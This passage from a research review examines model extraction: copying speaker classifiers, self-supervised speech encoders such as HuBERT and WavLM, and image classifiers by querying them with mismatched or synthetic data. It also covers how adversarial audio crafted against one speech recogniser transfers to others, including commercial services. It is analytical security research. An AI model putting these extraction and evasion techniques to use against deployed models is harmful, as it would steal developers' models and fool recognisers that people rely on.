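The recipe that reached 84.12% on speakers included pitch shifting and blending. In the speaker study, shifting the pitch of every clip cut accuracy from 64.80% to 38.82%, and mixtures of two clips gave 0.00% accuracy. Asano and Saeed didn't remove the audio effects one at a time, so some of them may have lowered accuracy while the rest of the recipe raised it by more.

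The conflict over pitch shifting may come mostly from the share of clips that were shifted. Each snippet got one of 14 effects, so only about 7% had their pitch shifted. In the speaker study, shifting half the clips lowered the score by 5.2 points. If the harm is proportional to the share of shifted clips, shifting 7% would lower the score by less than one point, which would be hard to notice without a separate test.

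Blending is harder to reconcile, because Asano and Saeed used it throughout training. They measured its effect on images, where adding MixUp to flips and crops raised accuracy on 100 classes from 55.05% to 63.50%. Blended sound should be at least as natural as blended photographs because, as Afonja and colleagues point out, overlapping sounds add together, whereas one object in a photograph usually hides another. This makes it more likely that a fault in that run, rather than anything about mixed voices, caused the 0.00%.

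Other differences could explain why one study did better. A list of 100 speakers has fewer wrong names to choose from than a list of 1,251. Asano and Saeed's networks took log-Mel spectrograms with 64 bands, which discard phase and blur fine detail, so the small distortions that pitch-shifting software leaves in a waveform would matter less. Asano and Saeed also trained with new blends in every epoch and a high temperature, which the speaker study may not have used.

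The scoring method may matter as much as any of these factors. Asano and Saeed averaged the network's predictions over all the one-second segments of a test clip. LibriSpeech clips last about 12 seconds, so each clip's result combines about a dozen predictions. The network in the speaker study took about one second of audio as input, and Afonja and colleagues describe no averaging. A surrogate that recognises the right speaker in half of the segments can still get most clips right if its mistakes are spread over many other speakers. An accuracy of 84.12% on whole clips could therefore correspond to a much lower accuracy on one-second segments.

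Research on compressing speaker-recognition models shows how much the training method alone can affect error. *Label-free Knowledge Distillation with Contrastive Loss for Light-weight Speaker Recognition* (2022) describes small networks trained to imitate a large one that had been trained on VoxCeleb2. The small networks learned from a mix of VoxCeleb2 and CN-Celeb, a Chinese corpus that was new to the large network, and were tested on CN-Celeb. With the same data and the same large network, changing only the loss function reduced one small network's error from 21.03% to 13.37%. Ordinary training on the true speaker labels gave 16.74%. These networks produced voice vectors instead of names from a fixed list, so the result doesn't transfer directly to extraction. But a 7.7-point change from the loss function alone is large enough to make comparisons between studies with different training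 methods unreliable.

No experiment distinguishes between these explanations. A useful experiment would apply Asano and Saeed's recipe to the waveform classifier with 1,251 speakers and score the surrogate one second at a time. If the surrogate scored much higher than 73%, the recipe would be the main reason for the difference. If it scored lower, the larger number of speakers or the waveform input would be the more likely cause.

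### Copying a speech encoder

Self-supervised speech encoders learn from unlabelled recordings and turn speech into vectors instead of assigning classes. Developers then train small classifiers on those vectors for their own tasks. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2022) copied two of these encoders, HuBERT Base and WavLM Base+, in *Model Extraction Attack against Self-supervised Speech Models*.

Their surrogate had two transformer layers, while each victim had 12. They first pre-trained it on 960 hours of LibriSpeech without querying the victim. They then sent the victim 0.1, 1 or 10 hours of speech and trained the surrogate to reproduce the vectors from three of the victim's layers. After that, they froze the surrogate and trained small models on its vectors, using labelled data for each test task. This kind of victim has no list of classes, so coverage in the earlier sense doesn't apply.

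One task was diarization, or working out who is speaking when. The diarization error rate is roughly the share of speaking time that a system gets wrong. HuBERT, the victim model, scored 5.88%, and the pre-trained surrogate scored 7.86% before any queries. The table gives the surrogate's error after queries chosen at random from three corpora.

| Source of queries | 0.1 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours |
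|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech (English) | 9.15% | 7.64% | 7.18% |
| AISHELL-1 (Chinese) | 9.09% | 8.25% | 7.21% |
| Wall Street Journal (English) | 8.55% | 8.44% | 7.80% |

Ten hours of Chinese speech worked as well as ten hours of LibriSpeech. Hsu and colleagues also tried choosing clips by their content or by how poorly the surrogate predicted them, which gave 6.88% and 6.90% for ten hours of Chinese, against 6.93% and 7.16% for LibriSpeech. Ten hours from the Wall Street Journal corpus barely improved on sending no queries. On the other tasks (keyword spotting, intent classification and emotion recognition), LibriSpeech usually gave the best results.

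The surrogate was worse at diarization after training on six minutes of speech than it had been without any queries. The amount of training may be partly responsible. Hsu and colleagues ran 10,000 training steps per hour of queries, so the surrogate with six minutes of speech had 1,000 steps and the one with ten hours had 100,000. As in the speaker study's capped runs, the effect of the amount of speech is confounded with that of training length.

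The mismatch in this experiment differs from the one in the speaker study. Hsu and colleagues tested queries from a different corpus than the surrogate's pre-training data. The surrogate and the victim, HuBERT Base, were both pre-trained on LibriSpeech, so the Chinese and Wall Street Journal queries were out-of-distribution for both. Unlike the surrogate in the speaker study, this one had already trained on every recording in the victim's training set before the first query, so it could rely on that training where the queries taught it little.

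WavLM Base+ is a more realistic victim because LibriSpeech makes up only about 1% of its 94,000 hours of training data. Ten hours of randomly chosen LibriSpeech clips raised the surrogate's keyword accuracy from 92.41% to 94.35% and its emotion accuracy from 57.7% to 61.95%. With unlimited queries, the surrogate reached 96.33% on keywords and 64.02% on emotion, compared with WavLM's 97.37% and 68.65%. Most of the gain in emotion recognition came from the first ten hours. The published diarization figures for mismatched queries cover only HuBERT.

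### Queries from as many speakers as possible

Hsu and colleagues also tested whether querying with clips from more speakers would help with tasks that depend on voices. Using WavLM as the victim, they compared clips chosen to cover as many speakers as possible with clips chosen at random. The speaker-identification score comes from a small classifier trained on the surrogate's vectors.

| Task and selection | 0.1 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours |
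|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker identification accuracy, random clips | 55.17% | 65.90% | 71.42% |
| Speaker identification accuracy, most speakers | 56.55% | 64.76% | 71.55% |
| Diarization error, random clips | 9.62% | 7.31% | 7.52% |
| Diarization error, most speakers | 9.83% | 8.35% | 7.74% |

Without queries, the surrogate had scored 65.80% and 7.86%. Choosing more speakers made almost no difference to identification and slightly worsened diarization, so it didn't solve the problem of having few queries.

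This is weak evidence against diversity because six minutes of LibriSpeech is only about 30 clips. The corpus has well over a thousand readers, so 30 clips chosen at random will nearly always come from about 30 different people. The deliberate method could add many more speakers only by picking unusually short clips. At ten hours, the identification scores differ by 0.13 points. That result is more informative because the two methods should differ much more in the number of speakers, though random selection would already include many hundreds.

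The number of speakers in the queries also doesn't measure coverage, because an encoder's surrogate has no list of speakers that the queries could fail to cover. The small classifier learns the speakers' names later from labelled recordings.

### Speech in another language

Chang, Yang and Lee (2021) compared corpora more cleanly in *DistilHuBERT*, a study of ordinary compression. They trained smaller versions of HuBERT on different speech corpora to predict the original's vectors, and tested each one in the same way. Hsu and colleagues later adapted this training method.

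| Speech used for copying | Hours | Speaker identification | Intent classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 960 | 73.54% | 94.99% |
| LibriSpeech, subset | 100 | 69.46% | 93.17% |
| Wall Street Journal | 81 | 64.14% | 90.22% |
| AISHELL-1 (Mandarin) | 150 | 67.65% | 87.29% |

HuBERT itself identified 81.42% of speakers correctly. Replacing 100 hours of LibriSpeech with 150 hours of Mandarin from AISHELL-1 lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on speaker identification and 5.9 points on intent classification, which depends on understanding English commands. The extra hours slightly favor AISHELL-1 in this comparison. Chang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop on speaker identification to the fact that a speaker's identity doesn't depend on the language. The Wall Street Journal corpus did worse than AISHELL-1 on speaker identification despite being in English, and they suggest that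 it was too small or its clips were too short.

Both results suggest that the features for telling voices apart can still work when the language and speakers change. They are weaker evidence about recording conditions, because all three corpora consist of read speech. Neither study tested a move from audiobooks to YouTube interviews, which is a different kind of change.

The small models also started with HuBERT's own weights in their lower layers and learned from vectors inside the network, and an outsider would have neither. The starting weights made no real difference with all of LibriSpeech, since a model that started from random weights identified 73.68% of speakers. Chang and colleagues didn't repeat this check with the other corpora, where it would matter more because the linear theory suggests that a good start should help most with mismatched queries.

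### Synthetic sound built from the inside

Kang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Rich Audio Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Towards General Sound Classification*, trained surrogates without any recordings. In most of their tests, these surrogates matched or beat surrogates distilled on real recordings. Their method, FRAMI, uses a generator that turns random numbers into spectrograms. They adjust the generator until the original model confidently assigns each spectrogram to a chosen class and its internal signals have the same averages and spread as they had with real training data. Another loss term favours spectrograms on which the surrogate and the original disagree.

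Earlier methods of this kind tend to produce a spectrogram with one brief sound in an otherwise empty clip, because that sound alone is enough to trigger the classification. For steady sounds, Kang and colleagues therefore require different stretches of the clip to produce similar responses in the model, so the whole clip contains useful sound. The surrogate then learns to match the original model's outputs and some of its internal signals.

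They tested two pairs of networks on city sounds (UrbanSound8K), general environmental sounds (ESC-50) and spoken digits (AudioMNIST).

| Dataset and networks | Original | Surrogate, real recordings | Surrogate, earlier synthetic method | Surrogate, FRAMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanSound8K, ResNet | 80.05% | 75.63% | 66.67% | 79.93% |
| UrbanSound8K, WideResNet | 77.65% | 75.27% | 63.44% | 78.14% |
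| ESC-50, ResNet | 68.25% | 67.00% | 59.25% | 67.75% |
| ESC-50, WideResNet | 64.50% | 63.50% | 58.75% | 63.50% |
| AudioMNIST, ResNet | 99.90% | 99.87% | 99.10% | 99.80% |
| AudioMNIST, WideResNet | 99.83% | 99.80% | 99.03% | 99.73% |

The comparison favours FRAMI, because the surrogates trained on real recordings matched only the original's outputs, without the hidden signals that FRAMI also used. When FRAMI's WideResNet surrogate was trained without those signals, it scored 77.54% on UrbanSound8K, still ahead of the 75.27% from real recordings, but it dropped to 62.75% on ESC-50, slightly behind. The baseline may also have been poorly tuned. On UrbanSound8K, a small ResNet trained on the true labels alone scored 76.70%, so learning from the original with real recordings made it worse. FRAMI's full lead on ESC-50 is only 0.75 points. All the scores there are multiples of 0.25 points, which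 implies a test set of 400 clips, so the lead amounts to three clips.

A copier who can only query the original model can't use this method, because adjusting the generator requires the original's gradients, which measure how its outputs change with small changes to the input. Kang and colleagues also used the hidden signals and statistics stored inside the network, which a prediction service doesn't return either. The result shows what well-chosen inputs can achieve, and it suggests that copying doesn't fail simply because real recordings are lacking.

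It also helps explain why the synthetic voices in the speaker study did less well. That study's generator had no information from the victim model, so many speakers got few clips or none. FRAMI chooses a class first and then builds a sound for it, so it can cover every class. A classifier for general sounds may also be easier to copy than one for voices, since these datasets have at most 50 classes and a dog's bark differs from a siren far more than one reader's voice differs from another's.

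### Work since 2023

No later study seems to have repeated the speaker experiment with other corpora, a stronger victim model or a classifier that takes spectrograms. No study published between 2023 and 2026 seems to have tested a mismatched proxy dataset against a keyword spotter or an emotion classifier, either. The 21-point loss has therefore been measured on only one small network and one pair of corpora.

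*Private Speech Classification without Collapse* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar set-up, but without the mismatch. The researchers trained a model on 20,000 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice to label speakers as male, female or other, adding noise during training to protect the individual recordings. They then trained a second model on the first one's answers to 5,000 other recordings from the same corpus, so that they could release the copy and keep the original private. The copy also learned from the true labels, which a copier wouldn't normally have.

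Their experiments include an extreme case of low coverage. With the stronger of two reported privacy settings, an audio-only version of the first model gave every test recording the same label. A surrogate trained on hard labels from such a model would learn nothing about the other two classes, however well the queries matched the private data.

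## Speech recognition: indirect evidence from whether attacks transfer between models

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text. No study seems to have varied the proxy dataset used to copy one, as the speaker study did for its classifier. But researchers have often tested whether a recording altered to fool one recogniser also fools another, which they call transfer.

Transfer can serve as an indirect measure of a surrogate's quality. A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, and the borders between them are its decision boundaries. An altered recording may sound almost unchanged to a listener and still lie just across a boundary. If it crosses the same boundary in a second model, the two models probably have that boundary in similar places. Many of the altered recordings that fool a faithful copy should therefore also fool its victim. Targeted transfer,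 where the second model must output a particular wrong text, is better evidence of similar boundaries than untargeted transfer, where any mistake counts.

Papers in this field call the first model a surrogate even if it has learned nothing from the second. Most of these models were trained independently on human transcripts, so "stand-in" describes them better.

A recogniser also gives a different kind of answer from a speaker classifier. It typically estimates which character each short slice of sound represents, and a decoder then merges a string such as "ccc-aa-t" into "cat". The usual score is the word error rate,

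$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the words substituted, deleted and inserted, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct text. If the speaker says "open the door" and the recogniser writes "open a door please", there is one substitution and one insertion in three words, so the rate is 67%. Enough insertions can push it above 100%.

### Identical training without transfer

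Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, trained nine versions of DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, on LibriSpeech. The versions differed only in their random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. The researchers took 98 clips that every version transcribed correctly and altered them to make one version output one of 11 chosen phrases. None of the 17,243 altered recordings made another version output the chosen phrase or even rank it among its ten most likely transcriptions.

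Training the models with the same random seed made no difference. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to graphics processors, which don't repeat a calculation in exactly the same way and so give the models different decision boundaries. A second kind of attack produced about 240,000 more recordings, and none of those transferred either.

These models had the same architecture and training data and agreed on all 98 unaltered clips, so a transfer rate of zero is not evidence that a surrogate learned from the wrong data.

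Some recordings did transfer when the target was easier, namely the text that the model ranked second most likely. The transfer rate was 6.5% for recordings with little distortion and 40% for those with more. With the third most likely text, the rates fell to 3% and 31%. The models apparently shared some of the decision boundaries close to the correct answer but not those around unrelated phrases.

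In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) dispute the conclusion that transfer almost always fails. They altered song clips to fool an early version of DeepSpeech, and for five of ten phrases, some of the altered clips also fooled Microsoft's commercial service. For "turn off the light", 87 of 92 clips worked on Microsoft's service, but none worked on the next two versions of DeepSpeech. Four of the five phrases transferred better to Microsoft's service than to the next DeepSpeech version, which is hard to explain if transfer depends mainly on how similar two models are.

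Chen and colleagues used an easier test, though, counting a recording as a success if the phrase appeared anywhere among Microsoft's five most likely transcriptions. The alterations were also loud, since the original clip had only about 2 to 16 times their power. At that level, the recordings may contain a rough imitation of the spoken phrase that any good recogniser could pick up.

### Which parts of a recogniser prevent transfer

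Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues later looked for the cause in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022). Removing or changing parts of DeepSpeech left the transfer rate at zero, so they built a much smaller recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine. They trained five versions in exactly the same way, measured targeted transfer between them, then changed one feature at a time and retrained.

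| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Pictures of handwritten digits instead of sound | 19% |
| Learned sound features instead of hand-designed ones | 60% |
| No recurrent layer | 88% |
| One label for the whole clip instead of a sequence | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |

A recurrent layer carries information from earlier slices of sound to later ones, so a small difference between two models can affect everything that follows. Longer sequences also provide more chances for one wrong character to spoil the result.

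The 99% figure is most relevant to speaker identification, which also assigns one label to each clip. It suggests that the failures with DeepSpeech come largely from transcribing sequences rather than from sound itself. A list of 1,251 speakers would probably lower the rate, as a larger vocabulary did, but nobody has shown that the rate would fall to zero. The researchers flattened each picture into a single row of pixels and processed it with features designed for speech, so the low figure for pictures doesn't prove that images transfer worse than sound.

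Transfer was also a poor indicator of fidelity in this experiment. In the first four variants, the five versions agreed with one another on 91% to 94% of ordinary inputs, but transfer ranged from 19% to 88%. Of these four, the variant with the lowest agreement had the highest transfer.

### What self-supervised pretraining changes

Newer recognisers are usually pretrained with self-supervision, then fine-tuned on transcribed speech. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, found almost no targeted transfer between recognisers without self-supervised pretraining, but partial transfer between versions of Wav2Vec2, a widely used pretrained model. The word error rate against the attack's target text, where lower means more successful transfer, was 48% and 61% for two versions fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, compared with at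 least 85% for the older kinds of recogniser.

*Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022), a larger follow-up, used three public stand-in models to alter 85 LibriSpeech clips and tested them on 12 other recognisers. It defines the success rate as one minus the word error rate against the attacker's chosen text, so a recording can score 50% with half the words wrong. The DeepSpeech study was stricter and required an exact match.

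| Recognisers tested | Number | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on LibriSpeech or the related Libri-Light | 6 | 50–81% |
| Pretrained on other or additional corpora | 2 | 20–22% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6–8% |

The apparent effect of mismatched data, a drop from over 50% to about 20%, is based on only two models. One, a version of WavLM, scored 21.7% even though its pretraining data included Libri-Light, so sharing a corpus wasn't enough to prevent the drop. It also had a different pretraining objective. The other, pretrained on Common Voice, was worse at recognising ordinary LibriSpeech clips, with a word error rate of 7.7% against 3.5% or less for the first six models.

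The evidence that pretraining itself matters is stronger. Olivier and colleagues compared two Wav2Vec2 models of the same size and nearly the same accuracy. One was pretrained and then fine-tuned on ten hours of transcribed speech, and the other was trained from scratch on 960 hours. Recordings altered using the same stand-in model achieved 43% success on the first and 11% on the second, measured by characters instead of words. Two unrelated sentences match on 15% to 20% of characters, so 11% means the attack did not transfer.

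They suggest that pretraining leads different networks to learn overlapping features. Hsu and colleagues' encoder surrogate benefited similarly from its own pretraining. In both cases, shared public data may make the models similar, regardless of what one learned from the other's answers.

Transfer can also depend on direction. *Hearing the Unspoken* (June 2026) tested untargeted transfer between Wav2Vec2 and the HuBERT encoder. Word error rates rose from 2% on clean speech to up to 19%, but recordings made with Wav2Vec2 did roughly twice as much damage as those made with HuBERT. Neither kind worked on Whisper, which has a different architecture. Fidelity is the same in both directions by definition, because it measures how often two models agree, so transfer must also depend on something else.

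### Surrogates that learned from a recogniser's answers

The 2021 review by Chen and colleagues describes one case closer to extraction. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers trained a surrogate to approximate a commercial recogniser. Recordings altered to fool the surrogate transferred poorly to the commercial system until the researchers added a large open-source recogniser as a second surrogate.

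The review attributes the difficulty to scale, since recognisers need far more training data than image classifiers, whose surrogates had worked after hundreds of queries. If so, the surrogate failed mainly because it had too little training data. The later success is weak evidence about the copy, because the open-source recogniser hadn't learned from the commercial one. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports complete success against 16 open-source recognisers and four online services, using stand-in models built without querying them. Perfect transfer therefore doesn't prove that one model is a copy of another.

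A mismatched proxy dataset may also matter less for a recogniser than for a speaker classifier. Unlike the speaker victim, a good recogniser gives correct answers for most strangers, and those answers can serve as training labels for any recogniser. Coverage is also less of a problem, at least for recognisers that output characters, because a few sentences contain the whole alphabet and the surrogate can spell words that never occurred in the queries. Accents, noise and unusual vocabulary could still cause losses, but a surrogate of the speaker classifier has to encounter each of the 1,251 names, and speech recognition has no obvious equivalent.

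### Stand-ins trained on matched and mismatched speech

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026), a study of a defence, provides the most direct comparison of training corpora. It considers an organisation that fine-tunes a public recogniser on private recordings and keeps the resulting model secret. Without a defence, recordings altered to fool the public model raised the private models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The attack did not involve copying the private models, which were vulnerable because they had started from the public model's weights.

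Nafez and colleagues then fine-tuned private models on Polish and Portuguese speech from Common Voice to resist such recordings. To test the defence, they trained two sets of stand-in models, starting from the same public models and using the same defensive procedure. They trained one set on Multilingual LibriSpeech (MLS), a corpus of audiobook readings with fewer speakers and cleaner sound than Common Voice, and the other on the private model's training data, changing only the random seed.

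Each column below is one private model, described by its language and the public model it started from. The figures are word error rates, so a higher figure means more of the attack's damage transferred to the private model.

| Source of the altered recordings | Polish, Whisper | Polish, Wav2Vec2 | Portuguese, Whisper | Portuguese, Wav2Vec2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean speech) | 12.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
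| Public model | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Stand-in trained on MLS | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| Stand-in trained on the private data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| Private model itself | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

In every column, recordings made with the mismatched stand-ins did 4.4 or 4.5 points less damage than those made with the matched ones. They added 84% to 88% as many errors above the clean error rate. Recordings made with the matched stand-ins did 7.6 to 9.3 points less damage than those made with the private model, so changing the seed reduced the damage about twice as much as changing the corpus.

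This suggests that mismatched data makes a stand-in slightly worse, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Nafez and colleagues give no error bars, citing the resources needed to repeat the training. The gap between the corpora is also oddly uniform across two languages and two architectures, even though the gap due to the seed varies by almost two points.

Several features of the design could make the corpus look less important than it would be in extraction. Before fine-tuning, all the models in a column already shared the same public weights and defence. MLS and Common Voice are both read speech, and the languages matched, so the mismatch is milder than between audiobooks and YouTube interviews. The stand-ins also never queried the private model. They were trained on human transcripts of different recordings, whereas in extraction they would be trained on the victim's answers to those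 recordings.

In the speaker study, mismatch mattered more than random variation, the reverse of the ranking here. Retraining on the victim's own recordings barely lowered accuracy, while changing the corpus lowered it by 21 points. Small differences between two training runs hardly affect accuracy but strongly affect transfer. A fairer test for speech recognition would train surrogates on one recogniser's transcripts of matched and mismatched recordings, then compare the surrogates' transcripts of ordinary private speech with the victim's.

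## Image and text classifiers: what changing the proxy dataset does

Researchers have tested image classifiers by keeping the victim fixed and changing only the source of the queries, an experiment that is missing for speech recognisers. The resulting loss in copy quality varies enormously. Unrelated pictures can produce a nearly perfect copy of one ten-class victim but a poor copy of another, even when the two victims are equally accurate.

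### One victim, several proxy datasets

Truong and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mismatch. The inputs may have a different format, such as greyscale pictures when the victim expects colour. They may have the right format but different content, such as house numbers instead of animals. Or the content may be right but the classes may occur in different proportions. They define this third kind as a change in the probability of each label given the input. This definition doesn't fit extraction, where the victim labels every query by the same rule. Their test leaves out some classes, which is another case of covariate shift.

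Truong and colleagues trained one victim on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, both with ten classes, and capped the number of distinct queries at 50,000. One source of queries was MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They enlarged each image from 28 to 32 pixels across and repeated it in all three colour channels to fit the victims' input. The surrogates learned only from soft labels. They tried four temperatures from 1 to 10 and two learning-rate schedules.

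| Queries | CIFAR-10 victim (95.5%) | SVHN victim (96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's own dataset | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Own dataset, five of the ten classes | – | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 93.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | – | 96.0% |
| SVHN house numbers | 66.6% | – |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

Using CIFAR-100 as the proxy dataset lowered the CIFAR-10 surrogate's accuracy by less than two percentage points. Truong and colleagues attribute this small loss largely to both datasets being subsets of TinyImages. With images of house numbers as the proxy, accuracy fell by almost 29 points, and with noise the surrogate did no better than guessing.

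In the table, photographs of animals and vehicles were enough to copy the house-number classifier, but house numbers were not enough to copy the photograph classifier. No symmetric measure of distance between datasets can explain this difference. The divergence in the theoretical bound is one such measure, so it gives the same penalty in both directions when the networks share an architecture, as these did.

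Truong and colleagues conclude that resemblance matters for complex tasks and that reading digits is a simple one. The noise results support this, because the noise was equally unlike both datasets, yet the digit surrogate learned a great deal from it and the other surrogate learned nothing. But variety in the queries may also matter. Photographs of many objects probably contain most of the edges and curves found in digits, whereas house numbers contain little that looks like fur or feathers.

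A proxy dataset on the same subject as the victim's training data can be less useful than one on a different subject. MNIST and SVHN both show the ten digits, but MNIST was 6.5 points worse for copying the SVHN victim than a proxy dataset on a different subject. The speaker study used only speech and noise as proxies, and nothing in between such as music or street sound, so it can't show whether this also happens with voices.

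Truong and colleagues used these results to argue for synthetic queries. Their method reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries, far higher than with images of house numbers but lower than with 50,000 CIFAR-100 photographs.

### Blending private and proxy pictures

A list of datasets doesn't show how accuracy changes as the queries gradually move away from the private data. Truong and colleagues therefore blended pictures from the two sources pixel by pixel:

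$$x_{\text{query}}=(1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{private}}+\lambda\,x_{\text{proxy}}.$$

The query is a private image at $\lambda=0$, a proxy image at $\lambda=1$, and an overlay of the two in between. With CIFAR-10 as the private data and either SVHN or MNIST as the proxy, the surrogate's accuracy fell as $\lambda$ rose.

The test confirms the direction of the effect, but a copier wouldn't face this situation. At $\lambda=0.9$, each of 50,000 queries still contains a private picture at a tenth of its normal strength. Someone with a tenth of the private data would instead have 5,000 intact private pictures and 45,000 proxy ones, which might produce a better or worse surrogate than the blends do. The value of $\lambda$ also doesn't measure the distance between distributions, since a half-and-half blend with MNIST may be further from CIFAR-10 than one with SVHN.

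Sound would suit this test better than photographs do, since real sounds often overlap, but the speaker study has no equivalent.

### Knockoff Nets and MAZE

The idea that almost any images can be used to copy an image classifier goes back to *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019). They reported that a surrogate trained with random images from a different distribution than the victim's training data performed well, even when its architecture differed from the victim's. They estimated that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service could cost as little as $30.

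Shafran and colleagues later re-examined the victim models that Orekondy and colleagues released and found that extra ImageNet queries improved the surrogate significantly when the attacker had little prior knowledge, but helped less as that knowledge grew. They attribute the benefit to a partial similarity between ImageNet and the victim models' training data, so these queries were only moderately mismatched.

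Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) ran a harder test in *MAZE*, using the Knockoff Nets attack on four victims as a baseline for their own data-free method. They queried each victim with another dataset's training images and trained the surrogate for 100 epochs on soft labels.

| Victim | Classes | Proxy dataset | Victim accuracy | Surrogate, proxy dataset | Surrogate, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
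| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 10 | MNIST | 91.04% | 47.26% | 37.59% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10 | CIFAR-10 | 95.25% | 92.77% | 77.68% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | CIFAR-10 | 97.43% | 89.86% | 18.61% |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 10 | CIFAR-100 | 92.26% | 82.56% | 10.00% |

The clothing surrogate retained only 0.52 of its victim's accuracy. (An earlier passage in the paper gives 0.41, but that figure matches the result for noise.) Querying the clothing classifier with handwritten digits was less than ten points better than querying it with noise, even though the digit and clothing images are both small, greyscale and in the same format.

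The traffic-sign victim had more than four times as many classes as the others, but its surrogate retained 0.92 with ordinary photographs. With noise, the surrogate retained only 0.19, so a task that is very hard to copy with noise can be fairly easy to copy with ordinary photographs.

Two of these tests overlap with those of Truong and colleagues. With CIFAR-100 queries to a CIFAR-10 victim, Truong and colleagues' surrogate reached 0.98 of the victim's accuracy, and Kariyappa and colleagues' reached 0.89. Both teams used the same proxy dataset, so the difference must come from the victims, the surrogates or the training. Neither team had much reason to tune the other's method. Kariyappa and colleagues report 89.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for their data-free attack, while Truong and colleagues' reproduction, with a smaller query budget, reached 45.6%.

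### A test on 389 public models

Results from one or two victim models that researchers trained themselves may not apply to the models people actually use. In *SECURITYNET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore collected 910 image classifiers that others had published and ran extraction on 389 of them. Every surrogate was a ResNet-18, a standard small network, trained for 30 epochs. The researchers first queried the victims with half of the victims' own training data, then repeated the attack on four of the five datasets with ImageNet images.

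ImageNet queries lowered average surrogate accuracy by 19.0% for CIFAR-10 victims, 27.8% for SVHN, 41.7% for CIFAR-100 and 21.4% for a collection of 200 bird species. The paper doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative losses. For the bird collection, the copier had about 100,000 ImageNet pictures in place of 5,000 original ones. Twenty times the volume didn't make up for the mismatch, even though ImageNet includes bird species.

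The SVHN result seems to contradict the finding that house-number classifiers are easy to copy with any data. SVHN surrogates lost more accuracy than CIFAR-10 surrogates after the switch to ImageNet, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because ImageNet pictures resemble CIFAR-10 more than they resemble house numbers. But the SVHN surrogates also started higher, retaining 0.95 of their victims' accuracy with the original data, against 0.80 for CIFAR-10. On either reading of the percentages, the SVHN surrogates still retained a little under 0.7 after the switch and the CIFAR-10 surrogates at most about 0.65, so the SVHN classifiers remained easier to copy.

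The surrogates were probably undertrained. Truong and colleagues lost almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they used the original data, while these surrogates lost a fifth of the victim's accuracy even without a mismatch. A larger surrogate did even worse, by 29.0% on CIFAR-10, as one would expect if 30 epochs on limited data were too few. The losses from ImageNet queries may therefore reflect both the mismatch and poor training.

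Zhang and colleagues also found that more accurate victims were harder to copy. The correlation between victim and surrogate accuracy was −0.69 for CIFAR-10 and −0.87 for CIFAR-100 when the queries were the victim's own data. If this applied to audio, a modern speaker recogniser would be harder to copy than the small network in the speaker study.

### Victims built on public foundation models

That pattern can reverse when the copier starts from a strong pretrained network. Developers now often build a classifier by fine-tuning a foundation model, a large network that someone else has pretrained on a huge general dataset and published. The copier can download the same network.

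In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2024) tested seven victim architectures on three tasks. The copier sent 5,000 random ImageNet pictures to the victim, received hard labels, and set aside a tenth of the labelled pictures for validation. The surrogate was ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, with every layer frozen except the last. In the results below, the victims were also trained with only the last layer unfrozen.

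| Victim's task and network | Classes | Victim accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | 80.74% | 82.97% | 73.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-L/16 | 10 | 97.61% | 94.53% | 94.28% |
| Indoor scenes, ResNet-18 | 67 | 54.70% | 36.87% | 40.22% |
| Indoor scenes, ViT-L/16 | 67 | 87.39% | 59.03% | 60.52% |
| Objects (Caltech-256), ResNet-18 | 256 | 67.75% | 47.42% | 46.23% |
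| Objects (Caltech-256), ViT-L/16 | 256 | 94.13% | 62.83% | 62.94% |

Raj and Varma conclude that foundation models perform better as victims but are easier to extract. The first row shows why they also measured fidelity, the rate at which a surrogate agrees with its victim. The surrogate in that row was more accurate than its victim but agreed with it on under three quarters of the images, so much of its accuracy must have come from its own pretraining.

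Copying is much simpler when the victim and surrogate share a backbone (the pretrained part of the network). If both use a frozen ViT-L/16, they compute identical features, and the copier has to recover only one linear layer. The theory for linear models then applies almost directly, although the guarantee requires soft labels. When Raj and Varma let the victims train all their layers, the advantage shrank. On CIFAR-10, fidelity was 93.96% for a ResNet-34 victim and 91.06% for a ViT-B/16.

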